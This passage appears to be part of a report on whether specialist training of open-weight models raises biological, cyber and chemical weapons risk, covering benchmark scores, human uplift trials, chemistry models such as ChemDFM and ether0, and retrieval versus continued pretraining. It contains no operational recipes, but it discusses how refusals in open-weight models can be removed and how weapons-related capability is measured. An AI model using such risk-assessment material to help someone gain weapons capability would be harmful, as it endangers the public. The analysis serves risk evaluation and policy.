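### Newer tests and newer models

Researchers have since written harder biology tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses four of them to compare 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, several Chinese models from 2026 and Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection. In three of the tests, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so lucky guesses are less likely than on WMDP. In the fourth, World-Class Biology, other language models grade written answers. The last column gives how far apart two independent scores must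 be to differ at the 95% confidence level.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Highest score | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 10 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 13 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 14 points |
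| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14 points |

Beam exceeded the expert reference on all four tests, and all 13 models did so on the test about human pathogens. Experts on the molecular biology and pathogen tests had the advantage of answering only questions close to their own field, while the models answered every question. But the tests reward broad recall of written material, which language models are unusually good at.

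Models still have room to improve on these tests, but the tests have too few questions to measure a modest improvement. If continued pretraining removed 13% of the errors of a model that scores 55% on the pathogen test, its score would rise by about six points, less than half the gap needed to detect a difference. Reflection ran each test three times, but repeating the same 100 questions does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few. Beam ranked first on the pathogen test by less than a point, which is very little evidence that it is better than the other models.

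Beam's developers used the usual filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but postponed filters aimed at particular harms until future models. They say they excluded operational hacking material from the training data. Beam and rival models attempted 50 private capture-the-flag challenges and could run up to 1,000 commands on each. The two best models solved 31 challenges and the weakest solved six. Most models solved nearly all of the easy challenges, but none solved more than six of the 14 hard ones, and only one model solved the single expert challenge. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones.

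Reflection notes that a better harness, the software that runs the model and passes it tool results, could raise these scores substantially. A comparison between a specialist and its base model therefore needs the same harness for both, though one that suits the base may not suit the specialist.

### From scores to human performance

A human trial can show whether the knowledge a model demonstrates on a question set helps someone. Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert scored the plans, and nobody carried them out.

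The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If the two models were equally helpful, the Kimi group would still have had at least two of the three non-zero scores half the time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial cannot establish that, because it had no group working without a model and a mean of ten people can hide a rare user who does well. Refusals may also explain part of Beam's lower score. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. The trial did not test a version of Beam with those refusals removed and its pretraining continued.

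A larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), does include people without a model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants with a little technical education wrote attack plans using either internet search alone or a language model, and experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model received expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers, most of whom were at Amazon at the time, confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. Expert-level instructions in a biology or chemistry plan were therefore not enough to show that the model had improved the plan overall.

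Neither trial involved laboratory work. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model a virology workflow. Half could use only the ordinary internet, and the other half could also use the leading commercial models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants were given no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed.

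The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% succeeded against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among people who attended nearly every session, the cell-growing difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

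With so few completions, the trial could have missed a large effect. The group with language models would have needed about 13 completions, 2.6 times the other group's rate, for the difference to count as significant. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. People with access also got further through the steps of most tasks.

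The models in the trial already did well on written biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Hong's participants still rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and those in the model group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping. A video shows how to hold a tool, which no amount of scientific text describes well.

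In the chat logs, the models gave useful step-by-step advice on growing cells, but they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for a cloning task that required exact sequences. Participants with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Continued pretraining on biology papers might correct some of the recommendations. It would probably help less with the sequences, since they have to be exact and ordinary software can check them.

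The trial used only commercial models, so it did not test whether a specialist open-weight model would have helped more. It does show that a large advantage on written tests can shrink to a small one in the laboratory. If that holds for specialist models, a gain of two or three points on WMDP would have very little effect on laboratory work.

### How far open models lag in cybersecurity

General models keep improving, so the value of specialist training depends partly on how quickly the base model becomes outdated. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

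That estimate covers a range of tasks, but open models remain much further behind on the hardest work, building a working exploit for a real flaw. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main test was ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress in exploiting 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

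All of Kimi K3's score came from partial credit. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model reached the final stage, running its own code on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. The agencies could give Kimi K3 only some of their tests, so their overall estimate of its ability is less certain. They tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, but customers get them with the safeguards on. For someone without special access, the practical gap between the best closed and open models is therefore smaller than these scores suggest.

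*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that AISI's figures measure only the gap between release dates, not the time an attacker takes to switch to another model or the time defenders need to put protection in place. A lag of four to seven months therefore does not show how much time withholding a model would gain. An attacker who already has a good specialist model might not switch at all, and one who is waiting for a better base may switch within days.

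Kimi K3 scores eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and an attacker can get that gain by downloading a file, so it serves as a rough standard for judging specialist training. Without scores for the security-specialist models on similar tasks, nobody can tell whether continued pretraining on security text would add as much. Kimi K3's weights are now public, so researchers could test this by training one copy on a published security corpus, fine-tuning a second copy without it, and running both on ExploitBench. The experiment would be expensive with a model that size, but a smaller open model would give a useful first answer.

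## Chemistry models and chemical weapons

Developers test for chemical hazards much less than for biological ones. Of the eleven chemical and biological tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, only one concerns chemistry. Yet specialist training has produced larger gains over general models in chemistry than in medicine or security. Most of those gains are in reading and writing molecules, which general models could barely do. It is unclear whether they help anyone make a weapon.

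### Molecules as text

Chemists usually draw molecules, but a language model needs text. Most developers use SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), which lists the atoms in order along the molecule's skeleton and leaves out most of the hydrogens. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO. Moving the oxygen to the middle gives COC, dimethyl ether, which has the same atoms but is a gas at room temperature. Ordinary prose gives a general model little training in how much this order matters, because two swapped letters there are usually a typing error. The model also has to learn that OCC and CCO both represent ethanol.

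Chemists use formulas and systematic names as well, and a useful model has to translate between them. It must also predict a reaction's products and a molecule's properties, such as toxicity and solubility in water. Alampara and colleagues point out that models give different answers depending on whether the same measurement appears as a string, a list of numbers or an image.

The supply of data is uneven. ChemPile, the open chemistry collection described earlier, includes 5.8 billion tokens of crystal structures but only 8,372 tokens, about a dozen pages, for predicting a reaction's yield from a written recipe. Software can calculate molecular data in any quantity, but somebody has to do an experiment to find out how well a procedure works.

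### ChemDFM: papers and textbooks

The main example of continued pretraining in chemistry is ChemDFM, which Zhao, Ma and colleagues built from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model (*Developing ChemDFM as a Large Language Foundation Model for Chemistry*, 2024). The survey *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) identified no other chemistry language model pretrained on a chemical corpus. Zhao and colleagues used 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million open-access papers and 49 million tokens from 1,400 textbooks, and mixed in general text as replay. By the earlier compute formula, one pass through the chemistry text would take between 1,800 and 15,000 GPU-hours.

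ChemDFM was then fine-tuned on 2.7 million chemistry examples and about twice as much general data. Around 60% of the chemistry examples involve molecules written as text, and most of the others are exam questions. Some of the questions came from MMLU, so ChemDFM's MMLU score would be a poor measure of forgetting.

The table gives results from ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks. The team sampled 100 questions from each task. The last column gives the best score among the dedicated chemistry programs compared, which can do only the task they were built for. The last row instead gives the chance that a model scores a random molecule with a property higher than a random molecule without it, so guessing scores 50%.

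| Task | Llama 2 13B Chat | GPT-4 | ChemDFM | Dedicated program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the formula for a SMILES string | 1.0% | 8.6% | 73.0% | not given |
| Write the exact molecule that fits a description | 2.0% | 17.4% | 45.0% | 32.2% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 3.2% | 23.0% | 49.0% | 93.8% |
| Say whether a reaction has a high yield | 0.7% | 78.2% | 81.0% | 96.1% |
| Propose starting materials for a product | 0.0% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 53.6% |
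| Choose the best reagent from a list | 16.0% | 45.3% | 23.7% | not given |
| Predict properties, average of five datasets | 42.5% | 59.3% | 77.7% | 83.8% |

On most rows, the gains over Llama 2 are far larger than chance could produce, even with 100 questions, where two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 14 points to rule out chance. Some of the gains reflect answer format, as in medicine. The yield task is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama 2's score of 0.7% means it almost never gave a usable answer, so the 80-point gap is weak evidence of how much chemistry either model knows.

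Llama 2 13B Chat is also a later chat model from the same family as ChemDFM's base model, not the base model itself. The main results do not separate the effect of training on papers from the effect of fine-tuning on instructions. I expect the instructions account for most of the gain in handling molecules, because papers usually draw molecules rather than print them as SMILES strings, whereas the fine-tuning set contains more than a million pairs of molecules and descriptions.

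The papers probably matter more for conversation. Zhao and colleagues wrote questions from chemistry papers published in 2023, after the training text ended, and judged ChemDFM's answers more accurate and relevant than those of Llama 2 and GPT-4. They published example answers but no score, so this is weaker evidence than the table.

### Fine-tuning without the papers

Most other chemistry models of the time relied on instruction tuning alone. LlaSMol, a 2024 model, was Mistral 7B fine-tuned on about three million examples covering fourteen tasks, including name conversion, property prediction and reactions. Its developers reported that it did much better than GPT-4 on those tasks without any continued pretraining. ChemLLM, from Shanghai AI Lab, also learned its chemistry through instruction tuning.

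Zhao and colleagues argue that training a language model on a fixed list of tasks wastes its main strength, because the resulting model cannot take on unfamiliar tasks or hold an open conversation with a chemist. If they are right, continued pretraining matters most for someone who needs general advice and least for someone with a well-defined prediction to make, who could also use the dedicated programs that beat ChemDFM by 45 points on reaction prediction.

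### ether0: reinforcement learning on chemistry problems

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model trained without a chemistry corpus. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained it from Mistral Small 24B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on 640,730 problems whose answers a program could check. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction.

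The team first fine-tuned the model on 14,021 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model, to teach it the form of an answer. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks, so they kept its wrong solutions too. They then trained seven copies of the model by reinforcement learning, each on a different group of tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned a single model on the copies' correct answers and trained it by reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

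In each step of the reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training strengthens or weakens it according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happened in as much as 90% of a training batch. The team therefore kept a list of problems with mixed recent results and drew on it more often.

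Accuracy on many tasks was very low after the first fine-tuning stage and rose greatly during reinforcement learning. The final model, ether0, beat every general and chemistry-specific language model it was compared with, including a version of ChemDFM, on all open-answer tasks. Some of its lead over ChemDFM is due to ChemDFM's older and smaller base model. On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a dedicated program, scored 64.1% on the same test after training on nearly 480,000 reactions.

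This recipe needs little text but a lot of computing. The last stage used 384 H100 chips for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, which is at least twice the estimate for ChemDFM's pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, that stage would cost about $74,000, not counting the seven earlier runs.

Narayanan and colleagues also report that ether0 lost Mistral's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation during training. They never trained it to use tools, and they expect it to do poorly outside organic molecules. It can answer a precise question about a molecule, but a novice who needed help understanding a project and choosing the next step would get more from the Mistral model it came from.

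Neither the ChemDFM paper nor the ether0 paper discusses misuse in its main text, although both teams published their model weights. Misuse matters most for toxicity prediction, which drug developers use to discard harmful compounds but others could use to find them.

### Facts, predictions and plans

Someone with hostile aims might use a chemistry model to recall facts, predict how a substance behaves, or plan laboratory work. A gain in one of these abilities may not carry over to the others, and the benchmarks cover them unevenly.

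| Test | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | Recall of facts close to hazardous ones | 408 questions |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety part | Recall of toxicology and safety knowledge | 675 questions |
| SciKnowEval, molecular toxicity | Prediction of toxicity | 870 questions |
| ChemLLMBench | Handling of molecules; prediction of properties and reactions | 100 sampled questions per task |
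| ether0's test problems | Design of molecules; prediction of properties and reactions | 18 kinds of task |
| Planning study by Gupta and colleagues | Quality of written plans | 137 participants in chemistry |

ChemDFM and ether0 improved mostly at prediction and at handling molecules. ChemDFM scored 79.8% and 89.9% on two toxicity datasets, while Llama 2 scored 51.7% and 45.7%, close to guessing. Dedicated programs had already reached 79.6% and 95.3%, so ChemDFM gave capable chemists little new, though it gave non-chemists a tool that accepts questions in plain English.

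Ether0's toxicity gains were probably small. Only about 6,000 of its training problems, under 1%, concern chemical safety or lethal doses. These are multiple-choice, and ether0 scored 50.1% on multiple-choice problems overall, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares 18 general models on the first three tests in the table. The models' rankings differ considerably between tests. Mistral Small 3.1, a close relative of ether0's base, scored 65.0% on WMDP chemistry but came last on toxicity prediction with 39.8%. Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same on WMDP, 64.5%, but came first on toxicity prediction with 62.9%. Knowing facts about dangerous chemicals evidently does little to help a model judge an unfamiliar molecule.

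Planning is harder to test. Even on paper, it requires a search, and recall is not enough. Alampara and colleagues cite an estimate that one type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks can produce tens of thousands of outcomes, and five types about 10²². Someone then has to carry out the plan, and none of these tests includes laboratory work.

One of ChemDFM's example conversations illustrates the model's planning help. A chemist wanted to alter one of two similar groups in a molecule, and the model's first suggestion would have altered both. When the chemist objected, its next response corrected the mistake and proposed two workable strategies. That would be useful to an expert, but a novice would probably have discovered the error only in the laboratory, if at all.

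### WMDP chemistry scores of general models

Two reports give WMDP chemistry scores for a wide range of general models. Blind guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.9% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | Meta |
| QwQ 32B | 69.6% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 67.2% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% | Meta |
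| CWM | 64.6% | Meta |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 60.3% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.8% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Human experts | 43.3% | cited by Shanghai AI Lab |

Every model scored higher than the human experts, but the human score of 43.3% comes from two people who worked without reference material. A chemist knows one specialism well and looks up the rest, while these questions cover many subjects and reward broad recall. The human score is therefore a low baseline, and exceeding it does not show that an eight-billion-parameter model knows more of the chemistry that matters in a laboratory than a chemist does.

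Given the margins of error on Meta's scores, Maverick's lead over gpt-oss could be due to chance, but its lead over the two coding models, Qwen3-Coder and CWM, is too large to be.

Reasoning raises these scores without any extra chemistry text. Qwen3 can answer directly or reason first using the same weights, and reasoning added 6.9 points to the 32-billion-parameter version and 7.1 to the 8-billion one. QwQ, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5, scored 9.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B. These gains are larger than the 1.6 to 4.8 points that continued pretraining added to fine-tuned models in medicine, security and defence. A rise on WMDP chemistry after specialist training could therefore come from better use of knowledge the model already had, particularly if the training also taught it to reason.

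Neither report tests a chemistry-specialised model. If specialist training removed 13% of the errors, as it did for Mistral 7B in the German study, the score of a model like Mistral Small 3.1 would rise from 65.0% to about 69.6%. That gain of about 4.6 points is smaller than the 6.7-point gap that this test needs. A model trained like ether0 might even score lower than its base, despite being much better at designing molecules, because it has lost some ability to follow instructions.

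### How developers judge the risk

Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add to chemical or biological risk, because CWM did no better than open models people could already download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concentrates on biological agents, and only one of the two catastrophic outcomes it considers includes chemical weapons. OpenAI set out to measure only the biological and cyber abilities of the version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made dangerous.

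Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risk, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to assess this further. For chemical risk, it averages five numbers: a model's error rates on the three knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two tests of harmful requests. A model is in the warning zone if this average is below 51.3%. By the published scores, only Llama 3.1 8B is outside the zone, with an average of about 68%.

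The average combines a model's knowledge with how often it refuses requests, which makes it a poor measure for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B passes mainly because it refused 93% and 81% of the requests on the two refusal tests. Without those refusals, its average would drop to about 33%, although its knowledge of chemistry would be the same.

The other models' refusal rates differed between the two tests. On openly harmful chemistry questions, most models refused fewer than one in five. Qwen2.5 72B refused 1.3% of them, compared with 59.6% of the equivalent biology questions. On the second test, which includes some disguised requests, most models refused more than half, and Qwen2.5 72B refused more often in chemistry (53.8%) than in biology (33.2%). Shanghai AI Lab nonetheless judges the chemical safeguards to be weaker than the biological ones. It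 prioritized biological threats in its own testing because of their cost, ease of concealment and potential for harm and disruption.

### Whether written knowledge is the obstacle

The case against worrying about written chemistry starts with how governments control chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons almost everywhere. The treaty lists chemicals of concern, requires member states to declare certain production and trade, and allows inspectors into chemical plants. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that the last of the declared stockpiles had been destroyed. These controls restrict materials and facilities, so they would work just as well if every would-be attacker had read every chemistry paper.

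The physical obstacles are also considerable. Chemicals do not spread from person to person as infections can, so the harm depends on how much somebody can make, handle and move without being injured or noticed. Alampara and colleagues describe chemistry as relying heavily on tacit knowledge, including a feel for procedures and the ability to foresee problems from past failures. Training on more papers gives a model little of this knowledge and its user even less.

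Those who disagree reply that the knowledge is scattered and that the hard part is turning it into a plan. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon are concerned that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to do this. Shanghai AI Lab makes a similar point about models that explain expert concepts in simple language. On this view, whether a model can tell a beginner what to do next matters more than a high score on a test of facts. ChemDFM's developers wanted that same ability for legitimate research.

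The planning study by Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, is the most direct evidence on this question. The chemical part had 137 participants who had taken at least one college chemistry course but had no chemistry degree. One group used only internet search, another used only a model, and a third wrote a plan with search and then revised it with the model. The experts scored the science separately from the practical, non-scientific side.

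The experts rated 69% of the chemical plans written with the model's help as containing expert-level instruction, the highest share of the four weapon types, compared with 19% for biology. Yet the model did not improve the scientific quality of the chemical plans. It helped somewhat with the practical side when participants revised an existing plan, but not enough to meet the study's strict criterion for a material gain. A gain had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans.

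There are two plausible reasons why expert-level instruction did not produce better science. One is that participants could find much the same information by searching. If so, continued pretraining on published papers would add little, since the papers are public too. The other is that participants could not tell good advice from bad or did not know how to use it. In that case, a model that explained things better might help more than one with more knowledge, and ether0's recipe, which damaged its ability to converse, would be counterproductive.

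The study is also a limited guide to open-weight specialist models. It tested one general model before that model's release, the scores are experts' estimates of what would have happened, and with about 45 people in each group it could have missed a modest effect. Still, a model trained further on chemistry papers would start from a high level of written instruction, and the chemical results give little reason to think that raising that level would have made these plans scientifically better.

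## Retrieval from specialist literature instead of further training

Training a model on a paper may add little if the model can look the paper up when someone asks a question. Several groups have tested this by giving the same base model the same documents through retrieval and through continued pretraining. Retrieval does much better than plain continued pretraining on questions about single facts. It is less reliable when the answer is spread over many documents or when the question and the documents use different words.

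### How retrieval works

Researchers call the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typical system works in five steps:

1. A program splits each document into passages of a few hundred tokens, which often overlap so that a sentence at a boundary still appears whole somewhere.
2. An embedding model, a small language model trained to represent meaning, turns each passage into a list of about a thousand numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
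3. When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the program ranks the passages by how well they match.
4. The program places the best few passages in front of the question.
5. The language model reads the passages and the question, and answers.

The match in the third step is usually a sum of products:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here the q's are the question's numbers and the d's are the passage's. With only two numbers each, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against one at (1, 0), so the program ranks the first passage higher. Some systems use keyword search instead, which scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

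In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind that a team at IBM used to prepare training data. A model proposes two queries for each question, and a second model drops any that are unlikely to add something new. The program fetches up to eight results per query, discards sites that block automated access and keeps two results it can read, so the model reads at most four documents. The team kept the number low because models tend to neglect the middle of a long input.

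### One fact against many documents

Suppose a single paper reports that an obscure soil bacterium grows best at 31 °C, and a developer includes the paper in a corpus of five billion tokens. The sentence with the temperature might be 20 tokens long, or one part in 250 million. In one pass through the corpus, the model trains on that sentence once, in wording that probably differs from any later question. Search is much easier because the bacterium's name is rare. The paper should rank near the top even among millions of passages, and it only has to be among the few that the model reads.

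Suppose someone asks which of 200 soil bacteria grow best above 30 °C. The answer may be spread over 200 papers, and a search that returns five passages cannot cover them. Repeated searches help, but each additional search makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each has a 90% chance of finding the right paper, ten searches all succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A trained model would not reliably reproduce 200 separate temperatures either, but it could do better on a broad pattern that many papers illustrate and no single passage states.

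Multi-hop questions require a system to find one document before it can find another. For example, a user might ask for the best growth temperature of the bacterium that colours a certain cheese. The paper on temperature may never mention cheese, so a single search may find only the article about the cheese. An agent can read the bacterium's name in that article and search again.

### Comparisons on recent events

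*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, is the early comparison that later work cites most. The researchers tested three open-weight models, each with seven billion parameters, on 910 multiple-choice questions they wrote about US events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They either trained the models on the relevant Wikipedia text or let them retrieve it. They also trained versions on ten paraphrases of each passage.

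| Model | As released | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Continued pretraining on paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval added between 23 and 42 points. Plain continued pretraining added two to six points to two of the models and pushed Llama 2 below the 25% expected from guessing. Paraphrases helped, as they did in the earlier experiments on news and films, but still left a large gap to retrieval. The design favours retrieval because the team wrote each question from one passage in the library, so there was always a single right passage to find.

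In a 2025 study by Abonizio and colleagues, training Llama 2 on many varied rewrites of 117 news articles worked as well as retrieving whole articles with a keyword search. When the search supplied the single best-matching article, Llama 2 did almost as well as when the researchers gave it the correct one. Accuracy dropped considerably when the system instead supplied the five best 512-token passages, possibly because this separated facts from the context that explained them. Finding the right article among only 117 was easy, however, and searching several million papers would be harder.

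In that study, the retrieval systems also lost more accuracy than almost any of the trained models on seven general tests unrelated to the news. The researchers put a retrieved article in front of every question, and the irrelevant articles apparently confused the model. An agent that can decide not to search should avoid much of this loss.

The most recent comparison is *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026). Yang, Song and colleagues built more than 10,000 questions from Wikipedia's coverage of 2024 and added an existing school-science set called QASC. Their retrieval system fetched 20 passages, and a slower model that reads the question and passage together chose the best four. They compared this system with continued pretraining on the same sources and with supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

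| Model and test | As released | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2024 events | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct, 2024 events | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |
| Mistral 7B, QASC biology | 35.3% | 60.2% | 36.7% | 80.1% |
| Mistral 7B, QASC chemistry | 34.5% | 62.3% | 35.6% | 81.2% |

Fine-tuning scored highest in every test, but the comparison favoured it. For the 2024 events, one language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many test questions probably cover facts the model had just been trained on. Fine-tuning also added an output layer for choosing among the options, which could have learned a shortcut like picking the longest answer, a good guess on WMDP. Someone using a model on a new subject would not have thousands of training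 questions written from the documents that contain the answers.

The low scores for continued pretraining are also weak evidence about large training runs. Yang and colleagues used LoRA on only part of each model, with a small learning rate, so the models may have had little capacity to absorb new text. The setup also favored retrieval, to a lesser extent, because the paper describes three worked examples only for the retrieval prompt, and examples help a pretraining-only model answer in the right format. Retrieval's gain of about 38 points on Mistral is too large for the examples alone to explain.

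### Biology and medicine

Retrieval helps most with events after a model's training ended, because the base model has almost no information about them. The gain is smaller on established subjects. In the 2023 study, Ovadia and colleagues tested models on five MMLU subjects and gave them Wikipedia articles on each. With no worked examples in the prompt, retrieval raised Mistral 7B from 55.6% to 68.1% on anatomy, from 68.1% to 75.7% on college biology and from 47.0% to 50.0% on college chemistry. Continued pretraining on the same articles added about two points in each.

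These subjects have 100 to 144 questions each, so only the anatomy gain is larger than chance would produce for two independent scores, and only slightly. The results of the whole study are better evidence, since retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons across five subjects, three models and two prompt styles.

The size of the gain is less certain. The team tried between one and five retrieved passages and reported the best score for each model and subject. They found no rule for predicting which number would work. With one passage, Mistral scored 45% on chemistry, below its 47% without retrieval. A user who cannot check the answers would have to guess the setting, and would get less than the published gain on average.

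Results on medical benchmarks are similar. Xiong and colleagues released MIRAGE in 2024, with 7,663 questions from five existing medical sets. They reported that retrieval from medical collections raised accuracy by up to 18% over step-by-step prompting, enough to bring GPT-3.5 up to the level of GPT-4. That was the largest gain among six models, so it overstates the typical benefit, but it compares well with the 1.6 points that medical pretraining added after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have compared Meditron or BioMistral with their base models while letting all of them search the same library, which would show whether the training still adds anything.

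FutureHouse, the organisation that trained ether0, reported in 2024 that its literature-search agent PaperQA2 matched or exceeded subject experts on three literature tasks, including finding answers in papers, even though the experts had full use of the internet. FutureHouse evaluated its own system, and the tasks tested only written answers. The results still show that a general model with a good search tool can answer questions that require information found only in research papers.

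### Security

Google's Sec-Gemini is a clear example of retrieval in security. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025) describe it in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* as a Gemini model connected to near real-time information from Google Threat Intelligence, the security company Mandiant, and OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. They credit these sources for its lead over other models of at least 11% on threat-intelligence questions and 10.5% on weakness mapping.

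Their post gives the scores only in charts, but they can be worked out from a later post, *Fueling AI Innovation in SecOps Products*, by a Google staff member, DrScott (2025). It compares Sec-Gemini with SecLM, the platform behind Google's commercial security products, and credits SecLM's results partly to better retrieval. The table sets both beside specialist models that answer from their weights.

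| System | Source of security knowledge | Threat-intelligence questions | Weakness mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Continued pretraining | 66.2% | 72.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General training | 64.6% | 69.0% |
| CyberPal 2.0, 20 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b | 75.7% | 87.4% |
| SecLM | Gemini models with retrieval | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| Sec-Gemini v1 | Gemini with live security data | about 86.5% | about 86.1% |

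CyberPal, the IBM model that Levi and colleagues trained on their search-assisted data, scores about 11 points below Sec-Gemini on the threat-intelligence questions and about one point above it on weakness mapping, a lead small enough to be due to chance. This makes sense because the threat-intelligence questions require a wide range of facts, which a search can supply, while weakness mapping requires sorting a flaw into the right category, a skill that improves with practice on examples.

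Google's figures are weaker evidence for retrieval than they look, because neither post gives a score for the same Gemini model without the data. Gemini is also probably much larger than the open-weight models in the table. A system with live vulnerability data might also find the record behind a weakness-mapping question, which would include the official code, and Google does not say in either post whether it prevented this.

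*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an independent benchmark, shows more clearly where security retrieval fails. It tests ten models on 1,860 questions based on four public catalogues and 321 reports from security companies. The models answered with no documents, with ordinary retrieval and with retrieval designed for each kind of task. Task-specific retrieval beat ordinary retrieval by up to 35.2% on linking entries in different catalogues, 16.0% on matching a report to catalogue entries and 11.3% on combining several reports.

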